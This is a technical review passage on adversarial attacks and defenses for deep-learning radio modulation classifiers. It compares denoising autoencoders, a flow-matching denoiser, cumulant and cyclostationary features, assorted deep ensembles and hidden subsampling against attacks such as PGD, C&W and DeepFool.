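Han, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Restoration Defensive Framework for Signal Intelligent Recognition Networks*, also detect attacks first, then use an autoencoder to restore signals perturbed by optimization-based attacks such as DeepFool and C&W. Restoration raised recognition by more than 40 percent. These attacks leave the signal close to a decision boundary, so a modest correction can return it to the correct side.

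### An autoencoder that copies its input

A plain denoising autoencoder did much worse in a 2026 conference comparison. Hwang, Choi and Hwang, in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Communication*, trained a small convolutional autoencoder to turn attacked signals back into clean ones and put it before a modified VT-CNN2. They compared it with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and FGSM signals. These are the accuracies in percent on RML2016.10a, over all SNRs:

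| Defense | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.02 | 17.59 | 10.80 | 29.41 |
| Adversarial training | 51.48 | 33.47 | 15.36 | 40.67 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 53.94 | 17.48 | 21.16 | 32.81 |

The autoencoder barely reduced clean accuracy but gave no protection against FGSM. Hwang and colleagues found that it reproduced clean signals almost unchanged, with a slightly narrower range of values. They argue that modulation depends on fine details of amplitude and phase, which a network trained to minimize squared error tends to smooth away along with the perturbation.

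The autoencoder can reach a low loss by copying its input because the perturbation is so small. FGSM changed each value by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, so returning the input unchanged gives a mean squared error of only 0.005², or 0.000025. Removing the perturbation can't reduce the error by more than that, and any blurring of the signal increases it. The loss measures the perturbation's energy but not its effect on the classifier.

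The autoencoder beat adversarial training under DeepFool. But DeepFool here went only 2 percent farther than the estimated distance to the decision boundary, so even a slight distortion could undo the attack. An attacker who went a little farther would probably cancel much of the autoencoder's gain. Adversarial training was the better defense against the other two attacks, and it lowered accuracy on clean signals by only 2.54 points. By the earlier calculation, it raises overall accuracy if FGSM perturbations affect more than about 14 percent of signals.

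### Preserving the features that matter

One remedy is to change what the autoencoder has to preserve. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks*, train theirs on clean signals in three stages:

1. Minimize the reconstruction error.
2. Add a penalty that encourages the autoencoder to describe each signal with few active features. The weight of this penalty rises gradually from 0.01 to 0.1.
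3. Add a consistency loss, which keeps the meaning of the rebuilt signal close to that of the original.

The middle of the autoencoder also cleans the features directly. It calculates a threshold from their statistics to find abnormal activations, then sets all but the K strongest features to zero. The module goes in front of an existing classifier, which needs no retraining.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on simulated signals with 12 digital modulation schemes and fading. Under white-box attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label, it was 82.1 percent accurate with a convolutional classifier and 83.2 percent with a transformer. When the attacks accepted any wrong label, the figures were 83.4 and 85.7 percent. Black-box attacks reduced accuracy slightly less.

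Yet removing the autoencoder lowered accuracy under strong attacks by only 4.02 percent with the convolutional network and 2.36 percent with the transformer. If the setting was comparable, the classifiers alone would still have classified nearly 80 percent of signals correctly. Undefended networks usually do far worse under a strong white-box attack, so the attacks may have been weak, or most of the robustness came from something other than the autoencoder.

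Keeping only the strongest features can also make gradient attacks unreliable. Croce and Hein's random search reduced the accuracy of an image defense of this kind more than PGD did. The radio version needs to be tested with a similar search, or with BPDA using a smooth substitute for the selection step.

Vector quantization raises the same issue. Zhang, Song and Wang (2025), in *Collaborative VQMAE*, use a vector-quantized masked autoencoder to represent and recover attacked signals. A masked autoencoder trains by filling in hidden parts of its input. Vector quantization replaces each internal vector z with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook:

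q(z) = the entry eₖ with the smallest ‖z − eₖ‖

A perturbation too weak to change any nearest entry has no effect on the rebuilt signal. If it does change one, the decoder works from the wrong entry, and the error can be larger than the original perturbation. Liu and colleagues warn that under strong attacks such errors spread through quantization and reconstruction. The derivative of q is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker would again need a substitute gradient.

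Hong, Song and colleagues (2026) rebuild the signal in *A Reconstruction-Based Defense Framework for Automatic Modulation Recognition*. According to Liu and colleagues, the goals are to recover the clean signal's semantic features and its physical consistency. Restoring physical consistency could help against a perturbation that no real transmitter would produce, but it would not expose one that turns the signal into a valid example of another modulation scheme.

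### The flow-matching denoiser

Liu and colleagues' own defense, from October 2026, learns to remove noise of every strength, and its training uses no attacks. It adapts JiT, an image generator that predicts a clean image directly. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a clean signal x, Gaussian noise ε and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Mix them: x_t = tx + (1 − t)ε. At t = 0 the result is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean signal.
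3. Give x_t and t to the network, which predicts the clean signal x̂.
4. Calculate the velocity that would carry x_t to the prediction in the remaining time, v̂ = (x̂ − x_t)/(1 − t), and compare it with the true velocity v = x − ε.
5. Update the network to reduce ‖v̂ − v‖².

This procedure is called flow matching because the network learns how points flow from noise to data. Since v also equals (x − x_t)/(1 − t), the loss simplifies to

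‖v̂ − v‖² = ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)²

That is the loss of a denoising autoencoder, except that the network is given the noise level and errors on lightly corrupted signals count more. The weight is 100 at t = 0.9, compared with 4 at t = 0.5. Copying the input therefore produces a large loss even when there is little noise.

The network is a six-layer transformer that divides 1,024 I/Q samples into 64 segments. An image generator would start from pure noise and move toward t = 1 in many steps. This denoiser takes the received signal as it is, adds no noise, and makes a single prediction from a chosen start time:

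x̂ = network(received signal, t_start)

The start time sets the assumed level of corruption in the signal. A low value leads to heavy denoising and a high value to light denoising.

Liu and colleagues tested nine start times on RML2018.01A signals at 10 dB SNR. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent. The numbers after the first three attacks are limits on the change to each I and Q value. DeepFool and C&W are at their strongest settings.

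| Attack | t = 0.70 | t = 0.80 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69 | 53.50 | 70.00 | 80.39 |
| PGD, 0.100 | 38.97 | 44.97 | 42.30 | 37.89 |
| PGD, 0.200 | 36.70 | 38.63 | 37.10 | 34.07 |
| Momentum attack, 0.100 | 39.40 | 39.23 | 34.60 | 29.50 |
| Momentum attack, 0.200 | 28.83 | 25.77 | 22.83 | 19.17 |
| AutoAttack, 0.100 | 32.33 | 41.00 | 46.73 | 49.30 |
| AutoAttack, 0.200 | 27.17 | 34.67 | 37.83 | 37.43 |
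| DeepFool | 34.22 | 50.46 | 60.12 | 71.50 |
| C&W | 36.33 | 46.67 | 61.25 | 70.67 |

The best start time depends on the attack. Under PGD, it was 0.80 at the lower perturbation limit. At the higher limit it was 0.75, which gave an accuracy of 39.80 percent. Under DeepFool and C&W, accuracy was highest with the lightest denoising, as expected, since these attacks barely cross a decision boundary.

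Choosing 0.85 instead of 0.90 raised accuracy under the weaker PGD attack by 4.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10.4. By the earlier calculation, the heavier denoising is worthwhile only if more than 70 percent of signals have been perturbed by this attack.

### Why denoising hurts clean signals

The "clean" signals in this experiment already contain receiver noise. If they have unit average power, an SNR of 10 dB means the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.21 in each I and Q value. The attacks changed each value by at most 0.1 to 0.2, so the perturbation was weaker than the noise in the training targets at every PGD strength tested.

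Receiver noise doesn't lie on a low-dimensional manifold, since it spreads over all 2,048 values. This limits what any denoiser trained on such targets can do. In a part of the spectrum that contains only receiver noise with variance v, the best prediction under the training loss multiplies the input by

tv / (t²v + (1 − t)²)

With v = 0.045, this factor is 0.87 at a start time of 0.90, 0.70 at 0.85 and 0.28 at 0.70. A perturbation that looks like receiver noise shrinks by the same factor, so the denoiser can't remove the perturbation without also removing the noise. It leaves most of both at 0.90 but removes most of both at 0.70, where the classifier receives signals quite unlike those it trained on. Retraining the classifier on denoised signals might recover some clean accuracy.

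Testing at a single SNR also makes the start time easier to choose. The same start time would leave a different share of the noise at another SNR, and a receiver in the field would receive signals at many SNRs.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Liu and colleagues compared the denoiser at a start time of 0.85 with a classifier trained on ten-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 70.00 percent with the denoiser and about 63.5 percent with the PGD-trained classifier, a relative gain of 10.20 percent. Under PGD, the denoiser's relative gain was at least 20.58 percent, or at least 7.2 percentage points at the 0.100 limit.

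The denoiser's advantage over adversarial training was larger under most of the attacks not used in that training. The denoiser was about twice as accurate under the strongest DeepFool and C&W settings, and its relative advantage under AutoAttack was at least 42.91 percent. Training the denoiser took about a twelfth as much GPU time as adversarial training.

The momentum attack was the exception, with the denoiser's relative advantage falling to 4.09 percent, or about one percentage point, at one strength. This attack accumulates the gradient over several steps, which makes its perturbations work better on networks other than the one used to calculate them. A receiver's robustness depends on the most damaging attack available, so this small difference is a better basis for comparing the two defenses than the large differences under DeepFool and C&W.

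The comparison is also fair only if both defenses were tested against an attacker who knew about them. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so any white-box attack on the classifier takes it into account. The denoiser is a separate component, and Liu and colleagues describe no attack on the denoiser and classifier together.

The results suggest that the attacks targeted only the classifier. At a start time of 0.70, the receiver was more accurate under the weaker PGD attack (38.97 percent) than without any attack (37.69 percent). An attacker who knew the whole system would have no reason to send a perturbation that raises accuracy. The difference is small and could come from testing on different samples, but accuracy was also higher under the weaker momentum attack (39.40 percent).

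AutoAttack also did less harm than PGD at the same limit, with accuracy of 49.30 percent against 37.89 percent at a start time of 0.90. AutoAttack should normally be the stronger attack, although both ran for only ten steps here. It probably did less harm because it perturbs only signals that the classifier still gets right and moves on from a signal once one attack works. That is enough to fool the classifier alone, but the denoiser can reverse some of the attacks that only narrowly succeeded. PGD instead pushes every signal as far as it can in its ten steps.

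### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

A proper test would run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser makes a single deterministic prediction, so PGD can follow the gradient through it, as it can through a filter, and find changes that survive denoising. Each step needs only one additional forward and backward pass through the transformer.

The same test was harder for image researchers, whose diffusion-based purifiers add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps. This long, random calculation makes gradients noisy and slow to compute. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that enough added noise makes attacked and clean images look alike, but too much destroys the content. *NADD* (2026) says this trade-off limits how well existing purifiers resist stronger attacks.

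This has led to disputed results. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the originally reported accuracy of the purifier DiffPure as 70.64 percent under AutoAttack on a standard image dataset, and notes concerns that randomness masks the gradient in such tests. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive evaluations of DiffPure insufficient. Its test used the full gradient, averaged over many random draws, and increased the number of steps until adding more no longer strengthened the attack. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) used 200 PGD steps, compared with ten in the radio experiment.

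*FlowPure* (2025) is the method most similar to the radio denoiser. It also uses flow matching and can turn an attacked image directly into a clean one. Its evaluation includes an attacker with full access to the gradients of both the purifier and the classifier.

Such a test could reverse the ranking of the radio denoiser and adversarial training, since the denoiser led by only about one point under the momentum attack at one strength. The best start time could also change. Heavy denoising removes more of a perturbation calculated without the denoiser, but an adaptive attacker would use changes that survive it, and heavy denoising would still reduce clean accuracy.

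Some attacks would succeed even if the denoiser projected its input perfectly onto the manifold of clean signals. At a limit of 0.100, the SPR is about 17 dB, and the perturbation has enough power to merge 16-QAM with 64-QAM halfway between their constellations. At 0.200, the SPR is about 11 dB, and the perturbation can merge QPSK with 16-QAM. In both cases, the perturbed signal is close to valid signals of either scheme, so projection cannot determine which scheme the transmitter used.

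Related denoisers for data receivers need the same kind of test. In *Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a pre-trained diffusion model to move attacked inputs toward more probable signals, then combine several predictions. They report bit error rates about ten times lower than those of other methods across a range of attacks. A lower bit error rate doesn't necessarily mean higher modulation classification accuracy, because a data receiver already knows the modulation scheme and only has to find the right point in its constellation.

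### Adding noise for a guarantee

A denoiser can also be part of a certified defense. If the receiver adds random noise to the signal, denoises it, classifies the result and takes a vote over repeated runs, the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier of randomized smoothing. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites image research in which this method produced useful certificates.

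The flow-matching denoiser, however, would certify robustness only to low-power perturbations. A start time of t corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of (1 − t)/t relative to the unscaled signal. At t = 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.176, which gives a smoothing SNR of about 12 dB for a signal with unit power. With 1,024 I/Q samples and 10,000 unanimous votes, the certificate would at best cover perturbations with an SPR of 35 dB or higher. Even the weakest PGD attack in the experiment was stronger than that, with an SPR of about 17 dB.

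Certifying 17 dB would require a start time of about 0.41, where the added noise has four times the signal's power. Accuracy on the denoised signals was already down to 37.69 percent at a start time of 0.70, even with no noise added. Training the denoiser and classifier together on much noisier signals could improve accuracy, but the added noise would still hide the differences between dense constellations.

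## Are expert features and mixed receivers harder to fool?

A denoiser cleans the signal, but the classifier still learns its own features from the I/Q samples, and some of those features are easy to disturb. Before deep learning, engineers chose the features by hand. Most of these expert features are averages over many symbols, which seem hard to shift with a weak perturbation. Another approach combines several networks that work on different representations of the signal, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all.

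### Cumulants

The best-known expert features are higher-order cumulants, which describe the shape of a constellation with a few numbers. Let s be a received symbol, scaled to an average power of 1, and let E stand for the average over all symbols. Two fourth-order cumulants are

C₄₀ = E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])²

C₄₂ = E[|s|⁴] − |E[s²]|² − 2(E[|s|²])²

A BPSK symbol is +1 or −1, so s², s⁴ and |s|⁴ all equal 1. This gives C₄₀ = 1 − 3 = −2 and C₄₂ = 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. Squaring a QPSK symbol doubles its phase to 90 or 270 degrees, so s² is i or −i and averages to zero, while s⁴ is always −1. For QPSK, therefore, C₄₀ = −1 and C₄₂ = 1 − 0 − 2 = −1. The same calculation for other schemes gives:

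| Scheme | C₄₀ | C₄₂ |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −2 | −2 |
| QPSK | −1 | −1 |
| 8PSK | 0 | −1 |
| 16-QAM | −0.680 | −0.680 |
| 64-QAM | −0.619 | −0.619 |

The subtracted terms make both cumulants zero for Gaussian noise. The cumulants of independent signals add, so receiver noise doesn't shift them on average, provided the receiver allows for the noise when it scales the signal. Huang and colleagues point out that this holds only for long signals. A short RadioML window has only 16 symbols, and their random variation alone gives a 16-QAM signal's C₄₂ a standard deviation of about 0.12, twice the gap between the C₄₂ values of 16-QAM and 64-QAM. Separating the two reliably takes roughly a thousand symbols.

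Channel errors also distort C₄₀. A phase offset of θ rotates it by 4θ, which has no effect if the receiver uses only the magnitude of C₄₀. A frequency offset keeps changing the phase from sample to sample, so the average used to estimate C₄₀ shrinks toward zero.

### Cyclostationary features and spectra

Other features use the signal's rhythm. A digital signal is cyclostationary, meaning that its statistics repeat with every symbol. To measure this, a receiver multiplies the signal by a delayed copy of itself and looks for regular variation in the product:

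R(α, τ) = average over t of x(t) · x*(t − τ) · exp(−2πiαt)

Here τ is the delay, α is the frequency of the variation, and the asterisk reverses the sign of Q. Ordinary noise does not vary periodically in this way, so for long signals it contributes almost nothing except at α = 0. A digital signal produces peaks at its symbol rate. A version without the asterisk also separates BPSK from QPSK, because it depends on E[s²], which is 1 for BPSK and 0 for QPSK. A Fourier transform over τ turns R into the cyclic spectrum. Huang and colleagues note that estimating it takes many samples, which limits its use at low SNR.

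The ordinary spectrum is simpler and shows a signal's bandwidth and the separate tones of frequency-shift keying. Older systems used a decision tree or an SVM to identify the modulation from these features. One such system combined three entropy measures and exceeded 90 percent accuracy below 0 dB, but it distinguished only seven schemes.

### Can a weak perturbation move an average?

The argument for expert features is that a small change to each symbol should mostly cancel out in an average. Whether it does depends on how the perturbation relates to the signal. If an attacker adds a small δ to every 16-QAM symbol, C₄₂ changes by approximately

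4 · E[(|s|² − 1.32) · Re(s*δ)]

where Re(s*δ) is positive if the perturbation pushes the symbol outward and negative if it pushes inward. When δ is independent of the symbols, the pushes cancel. A perturbation with 1 percent of the signal's power then shifts C₄₂ by only about 0.013, and that comes from the increase in total power.

An attacker who knows the symbols can perturb each one so that every change moves C₄₂ in the same direction, and lengthening the signal no longer helps the classifier. The most efficient perturbation for 16-QAM moves the four inner points inward by about 7 percent, the eight middle points inward by 2 percent, and the four corners outward by 3 percent. This gives the signal the C₄₂ of 64-QAM at an SPR of about 30 dB. Turning one constellation into the other takes an SPR of 13.2 dB, or about 50 times as much perturbation power. A classifier that relies on C₄₂ is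 therefore much easier to fool on this pair than a maximum likelihood classifier.

The fourth power also makes the average sensitive to single large values. In a window of 128 QPSK symbols, stretching only one symbol to 2.4 times its amplitude moves C₄₂ halfway to the value for 16-QAM. This perturbation has an SPR of 18 dB.

The cyclic spectrum has the same weakness. Multiplying a signal by 1 + 0.1 · exp(2πiαt) adds a perturbation at an SPR of 20 dB and creates a false peak with 10 percent of the signal's power. An independent perturbation of equal power could contribute only about 1 percent.

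These features should therefore work better against a distant jammer than against a transmitter hiding its own modulation, because the jammer can't align a perturbation with symbols it hasn't received yet unless they are predictable, as in a preamble.

### Direct attacks on feature-based classifiers

Maroto and colleagues ran the aligned attack on a classifier that applies logistic regression, a simple linear method, to higher-order cumulants. This was part of the four-scheme test described earlier, which they limited to BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM because the cumulant classifier couldn't handle more. The table gives accuracy in percent, without an attack and under white-box PGD:

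| Classifier | Clean | 25 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR | 15 dB SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulants | 97.7 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| VT-CNN2 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 |
| ResNet | 100.0 | 39.3 | 27.9 | 15.2 |

The cumulant classifier did worst in every column, and adding noise after the perturbation made almost no difference to its results. Maroto and colleagues explain that cumulants are calculated from the signal's correlations with itself, which random noise doesn't affect but a perturbation calculated from the signal does.

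The drop at 25 dB is even larger than expected from the cumulants. If the thresholds were halfway between the ideal values, an attack of that strength should make the classifier confuse 16-QAM with 64-QAM but still classify BPSK and QPSK correctly, so accuracy should stay at 50 percent or more. The fitted decision boundaries may have been much closer to the clean signals than those halfway thresholds.

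Changing the learning method alone doesn't help. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), perturbations calculated on a deep network harmed conventional machine-learning classifiers just as much, although the attacker had no access to those classifiers.

### The assorted deep ensemble

The best-known mixed receiver combines networks instead of expert features. In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) trained four kinds of network on I/Q samples and again on the signal's discrete Fourier transform. The networks were fully connected (FCNN), convolutional (CNN), recurrent (RNN), and combined convolutional and recurrent (CRNN).

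They used four schemes from each of two datasets: CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK from RML2016.10a, and on-off keying, 8ASK, BPSK and FM from RML2018.01A. They kept one in eight samples of the longer RML2018.01A signals, so every input had 128. The main tests used an SNR of 18 dB. Without an attack, the accuracies in percent were:

| Network | 2016, I/Q | 2016, frequency | 2018, I/Q | 2018, frequency |
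|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN | 92.78 | 92.22 | 99.35 | 99.10 |
| CNN | 99.19 | 99.25 | 99.59 | 99.72 |
| RNN | 93.61 | 92.53 | 98.58 | 99.15 |
| CRNN | 99.61 | 98.92 | 99.59 | 99.63 |

Sahay and colleagues built the ensemble from CNNs and CRNNs because attacks calculated on other networks harmed them least. It has eight members, four for each kind of input. They trained each member on the full training set plus 30 noisy copies of every signal, starting from different random weights. The receiver averages the eight sets of output probabilities and picks the scheme with the highest average.

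In the main test, the attacker didn't know the members or their inputs and calculated perturbations on VT-CNN2. The first column below shows accuracy under the PGD-like BIM attack at a PNR of 8 dB, which is an SPR of about 10 dB at this SNR. The other columns are for the C&W attack at its lowest confidence setting, calculated on a separate version of VT-CNN2 for each kind of input. All results are for RML2016.10a.

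| Defense | BIM, I/Q | C&W, I/Q | C&W, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.23 | 16.53 | 11.94 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 25.94 | 75.25 | 36.92 |
| Gaussian smoothing (training noise only) | 47.86 | 96.42 | 40.22 |
| Autoencoder pre-training | 65.33 | 87.00 | 94.02 |
| Assorted deep ensemble | 90.53 | 99.67 | 99.58 |

The ordinary ensemble averages networks of one design with one kind of input. It gained less than four points under BIM, so averaging alone achieves little if the members share the same weaknesses. But the assorted ensemble differs from it in design, input and training noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frequency inputs. On RML2018.01A, where the attacks were weaker to begin with, the assorted ensemble did about as well as autoencoder pre-training.

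Sahay and colleagues report clean accuracy for single networks but not for the whole ensemble. The ensemble's clean accuracy must be close to 99 percent, since its accuracy was above 99.5 percent even under the C&W attacks in the table. This is a small loss of accuracy, but the test used strong signals in four schemes, chosen because networks classify them equally well from I/Q samples and from frequencies. Such an ensemble could have much lower clean accuracy on 16-QAM and 64-QAM, or on all 11 schemes.

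Some of the attacks were also weak. Raising C&W's confidence setting should push a perturbation further past the decision boundary and help it transfer. Yet VT-CNN2's own accuracy under the I/Q attack rose from 16.53 to 94.13 percent as the setting increased, so at the highest setting the attack mostly failed on the network it was designed for. In another test, Sahay and colleagues held the PNR at 5 dB and found that the ensemble's accuracy under FGSM was steady at every SNR above 2 dB. At an SNR of 4 dB, that perturbation is stronger than the signal. An attacker with that much power could replace the signal with one in another modulation, so the steady accuracy reflects the transferred attack's poor use of its power more than the ensemble's limits.

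### Why attacks transfer poorly between time and frequency

Sahay and colleagues also tested pairs of networks with the same design but different inputs. The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent, under attacks calculated on one network of the pair.

| Dataset and design | Attack | PNR | Attacked network | Network with the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, CNN | FGSM on I/Q | 5 dB | 39.14 | 89.50 |
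| 2016, CRNN | FGSM on frequency | 5 dB | 31.03 | 94.25 |
| 2018, CNN | FGSM on I/Q | 10 dB | 43.81 | 87.18 |
| 2018, FCNN | FGSM on I/Q | 10 dB | 51.74 | 70.67 |
| 2018, CRNN | FGSM on I/Q | 10 dB | 25.87 | 40.36 |
| 2018, CNN | BIM on frequency | 5 dB | 59.89 | 64.04 |

Changing the input helped by more than 50 points in some cases and by about 4 in others. A few rows of the full results suggest that an attack got stuck. For example, both networks became *more* accurate when the PNR of the BIM attack on the last pair rose from 5 to 10 dB.

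The Fourier transform is a reversible linear operation that keeps the ratio of signal power to perturbation power, so it doesn't remove the perturbation or hide any information. But it changes the function the network learns. A convolutional layer combines neighboring inputs, and neighbors in frequency are not neighbors in time, so the time-domain and frequency-domain networks learn different patterns and their gradients point in different directions. Sahay and colleagues attribute the ensemble's success to this mismatch.

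Architecture can't be the whole explanation. A fully connected layer can represent the Fourier transform or its inverse, so the two FCNNs can in principle learn the same function, yet the second was 19 points more accurate under the attack on the first. Separate training runs are apparently enough to produce some mismatch.

The shape of the perturbation may also make frequency-based networks harder to fool. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) observes that attacks designed in the time domain make abrupt changes to the signal, which add high-frequency components. A frequency-based network can easily learn to ignore a part of the spectrum where the signal has little power. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* offers some evidence for this from radio fingerprinting. Its classifier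 used short-time spectra and relied mainly on middle frequencies. Perturbations with an l2 limit fell mostly on high frequencies and those with an l-infinity limit on low ones, so both largely missed the frequencies the classifier used. However, an attacker could also perturb the middle frequencies.

### An attacker who knows every member

If F is the Fourier transform, fᵢ the four networks that use I/Q samples and gᵢ the four that use frequencies, the ensemble's output is

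(1/8) · [Σ fᵢ(x) + Σ gᵢ(Fx)]

and its gradient is

(1/8) · [Σ ∇fᵢ(x) + Σ Fᴴ∇gᵢ(Fx)]

Fᴴ is the inverse transform apart from a constant factor, and a computer applies it almost instantly. The gradient is exact, so PGD can attack all eight members using eight passes per step. The attacker should use the networks' raw scores rather than their probabilities, because members this accurate are probably overconfident, which can make the gradient vanish.

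A perturbation needs more power to fool several networks at once. If the eight members are equally sensitive and their gradients are perpendicular, the gradient of the average score is shorter than each member's gradient by a factor of √8, so the attacker needs eight times the power, or 9 dB more. If the four members in each domain instead share one gradient direction, only the mismatch between domains remains, and the attacker needs only 3 dB more. These rough estimates treat the scores as linear, but a few extra decibels would be a far smaller benefit than the black-box results suggest.

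No one seems to have published a white-box test of the ensemble, and Sahay and colleagues claim only that it protects against black-box attacks. Sahay's master's thesis, *Mitigating Adversarial Interference in Deep Learning-based Wireless Signal Classification Receivers*, also reserves the ensemble for attackers with partial or no knowledge. It uses a retrained classifier and a detector against white-box attackers.

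Even a black-box attacker could do better than in these experiments by computing the perturbation on several substitute networks, including some with frequency inputs. Besides the in-band attacks on filters, *Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Frequency Domain Transformation and Channel Awareness* describes a way to shape perturbations in frequency while accounting for the attacker's channel.

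### Hiding which samples the receiver uses

A receiver can also keep its input secret by classifying only some of the samples. Yi and El Gamal (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling*, studied this with a ResNet on RML2016.10b. They originally meant to save computation. They compared evenly spaced samples with four selections made by neural networks, which rank the 128 sample positions by how much each contributes to the classification.

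The attack was C&W at a PNR of 0 dB. When the attacker didn't know the selection, Yi and El Gamal averaged the results over wrong guesses. The table shows accuracy in percent over all SNRs, with evenly spaced samples:

| Samples used | No attack | Selection hidden | Selection known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59.3 | 52.1 | 34.9 |
| 32 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 29.2 |

Keeping the sample selection secret gained 17 points when the classifier kept 64 samples. The classifier's gradient is zero for every sample it discards, so a perturbation designed for the wrong selection puts much of its power into samples the receiver doesn't use. If the attacker's and receiver's selections each contain 16 of the 128 positions and are otherwise unrelated, they will share only about two positions.

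With 16 samples, the attack barely reduced accuracy when the selection was hidden, but accuracy under attack was still eight points lower than with 64 samples. Discarding more of the signal therefore loses more accuracy than it protects. Learned selections of 64 samples did worse than evenly spaced ones, scoring 56.2 to 56.9 percent on clean signals and 44.4 to 46.6 percent under attack with the selection hidden.

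Yi and El Gamal call the attack with a known selection white-box, but they calculated it on a separately trained copy of the classifier. That is usually called a grey-box attack, and an attacker with the actual weights would probably do more damage. Hiding the selection also gives weak protection. An attacker who suspects five possible selections can average the gradient over all of them, as in attacks on randomized defenses. At eight samples per symbol, neighboring samples are similar, so a smooth perturbation would affect any evenly spaced selection. Some of its power would fall on unused samples, a loss of about 3 dB if the receiver keeps half of them and 9 dB if it keeps an eighth. Yi and El Gamal suggest switching selections occasionally so that the current one doesn't leak, which would require a trained classifier for each.

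### Mixed receivers since 2025

Recent classifiers often combine several signal representations, usually to cope with noise. *Self-Weighted Convolutional Neural Networks for RF Signal Classification* lists constellation images, I/Q samples, amplitude and phase, frequency sequences and fused inputs among the inputs in use. *Boosting Automatic Modulation Recognition in Wireless Communications* (2025), which uses frequency information, reports an accuracy gain of up to 15.79 percent on RML2018.01A at an SNR of 4 dB.

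*MCANet* (2025) combines more kinds of input. Two ResNet branches process the constellation diagram and the eye diagram, which overlays many symbol-length pieces of the waveform. A transformer processes wavelet features, which describe how the signal's frequencies change over time, and an attention module merges the results. The design strengthens low frequencies and suppresses high ones, which helps against broadband noise, but an attacker can keep the perturbation inside the signal's band.

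Testing receivers that use images also requires a carefully designed attack. Drawing a constellation diagram assigns each symbol to a pixel, and a small perturbation usually leaves the symbol in the same pixel. If the software draws hard-edged pixels, the gradient through the image is zero, and standard PGD would make the image branch look robust when it isn't. A tester should compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the drawing step, as in BPDA.

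Huang and colleagues propose that future receivers weight their inputs by SNR, relying on cyclic spectra when the signal is weak and on the constellation when it is strong. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to adversarial attacks with a two-branch system that weights its branches by how suspicious a signal looks. Variable weights suit changing conditions, but an attacker can manipulate them too. A perturbation that raises the weight of the most fragile branch needs to fool only that branch.

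A receiver could instead use expert features as a check and reject any signal whose cumulants don't match the network's answer. This would stop an attacker who ignores the check, but one who knows about it can often pass it with little extra power. To disguise a 16-QAM signal as 64-QAM, the attacker has to shift C₄₂ by 0.061, which a weak perturbation, at an SPR of about 30 dB, can do. If the wrong label has nearly the same cumulants as the right one, the attacker only has to leave them unchanged. Holding five such statistics fixed rules out roughly five of the 256 directions in which a perturbation can change a short window. The attacker therefore loses only about 2 percent of the perturbation's power, unless the network's output depends heavily on those directions.
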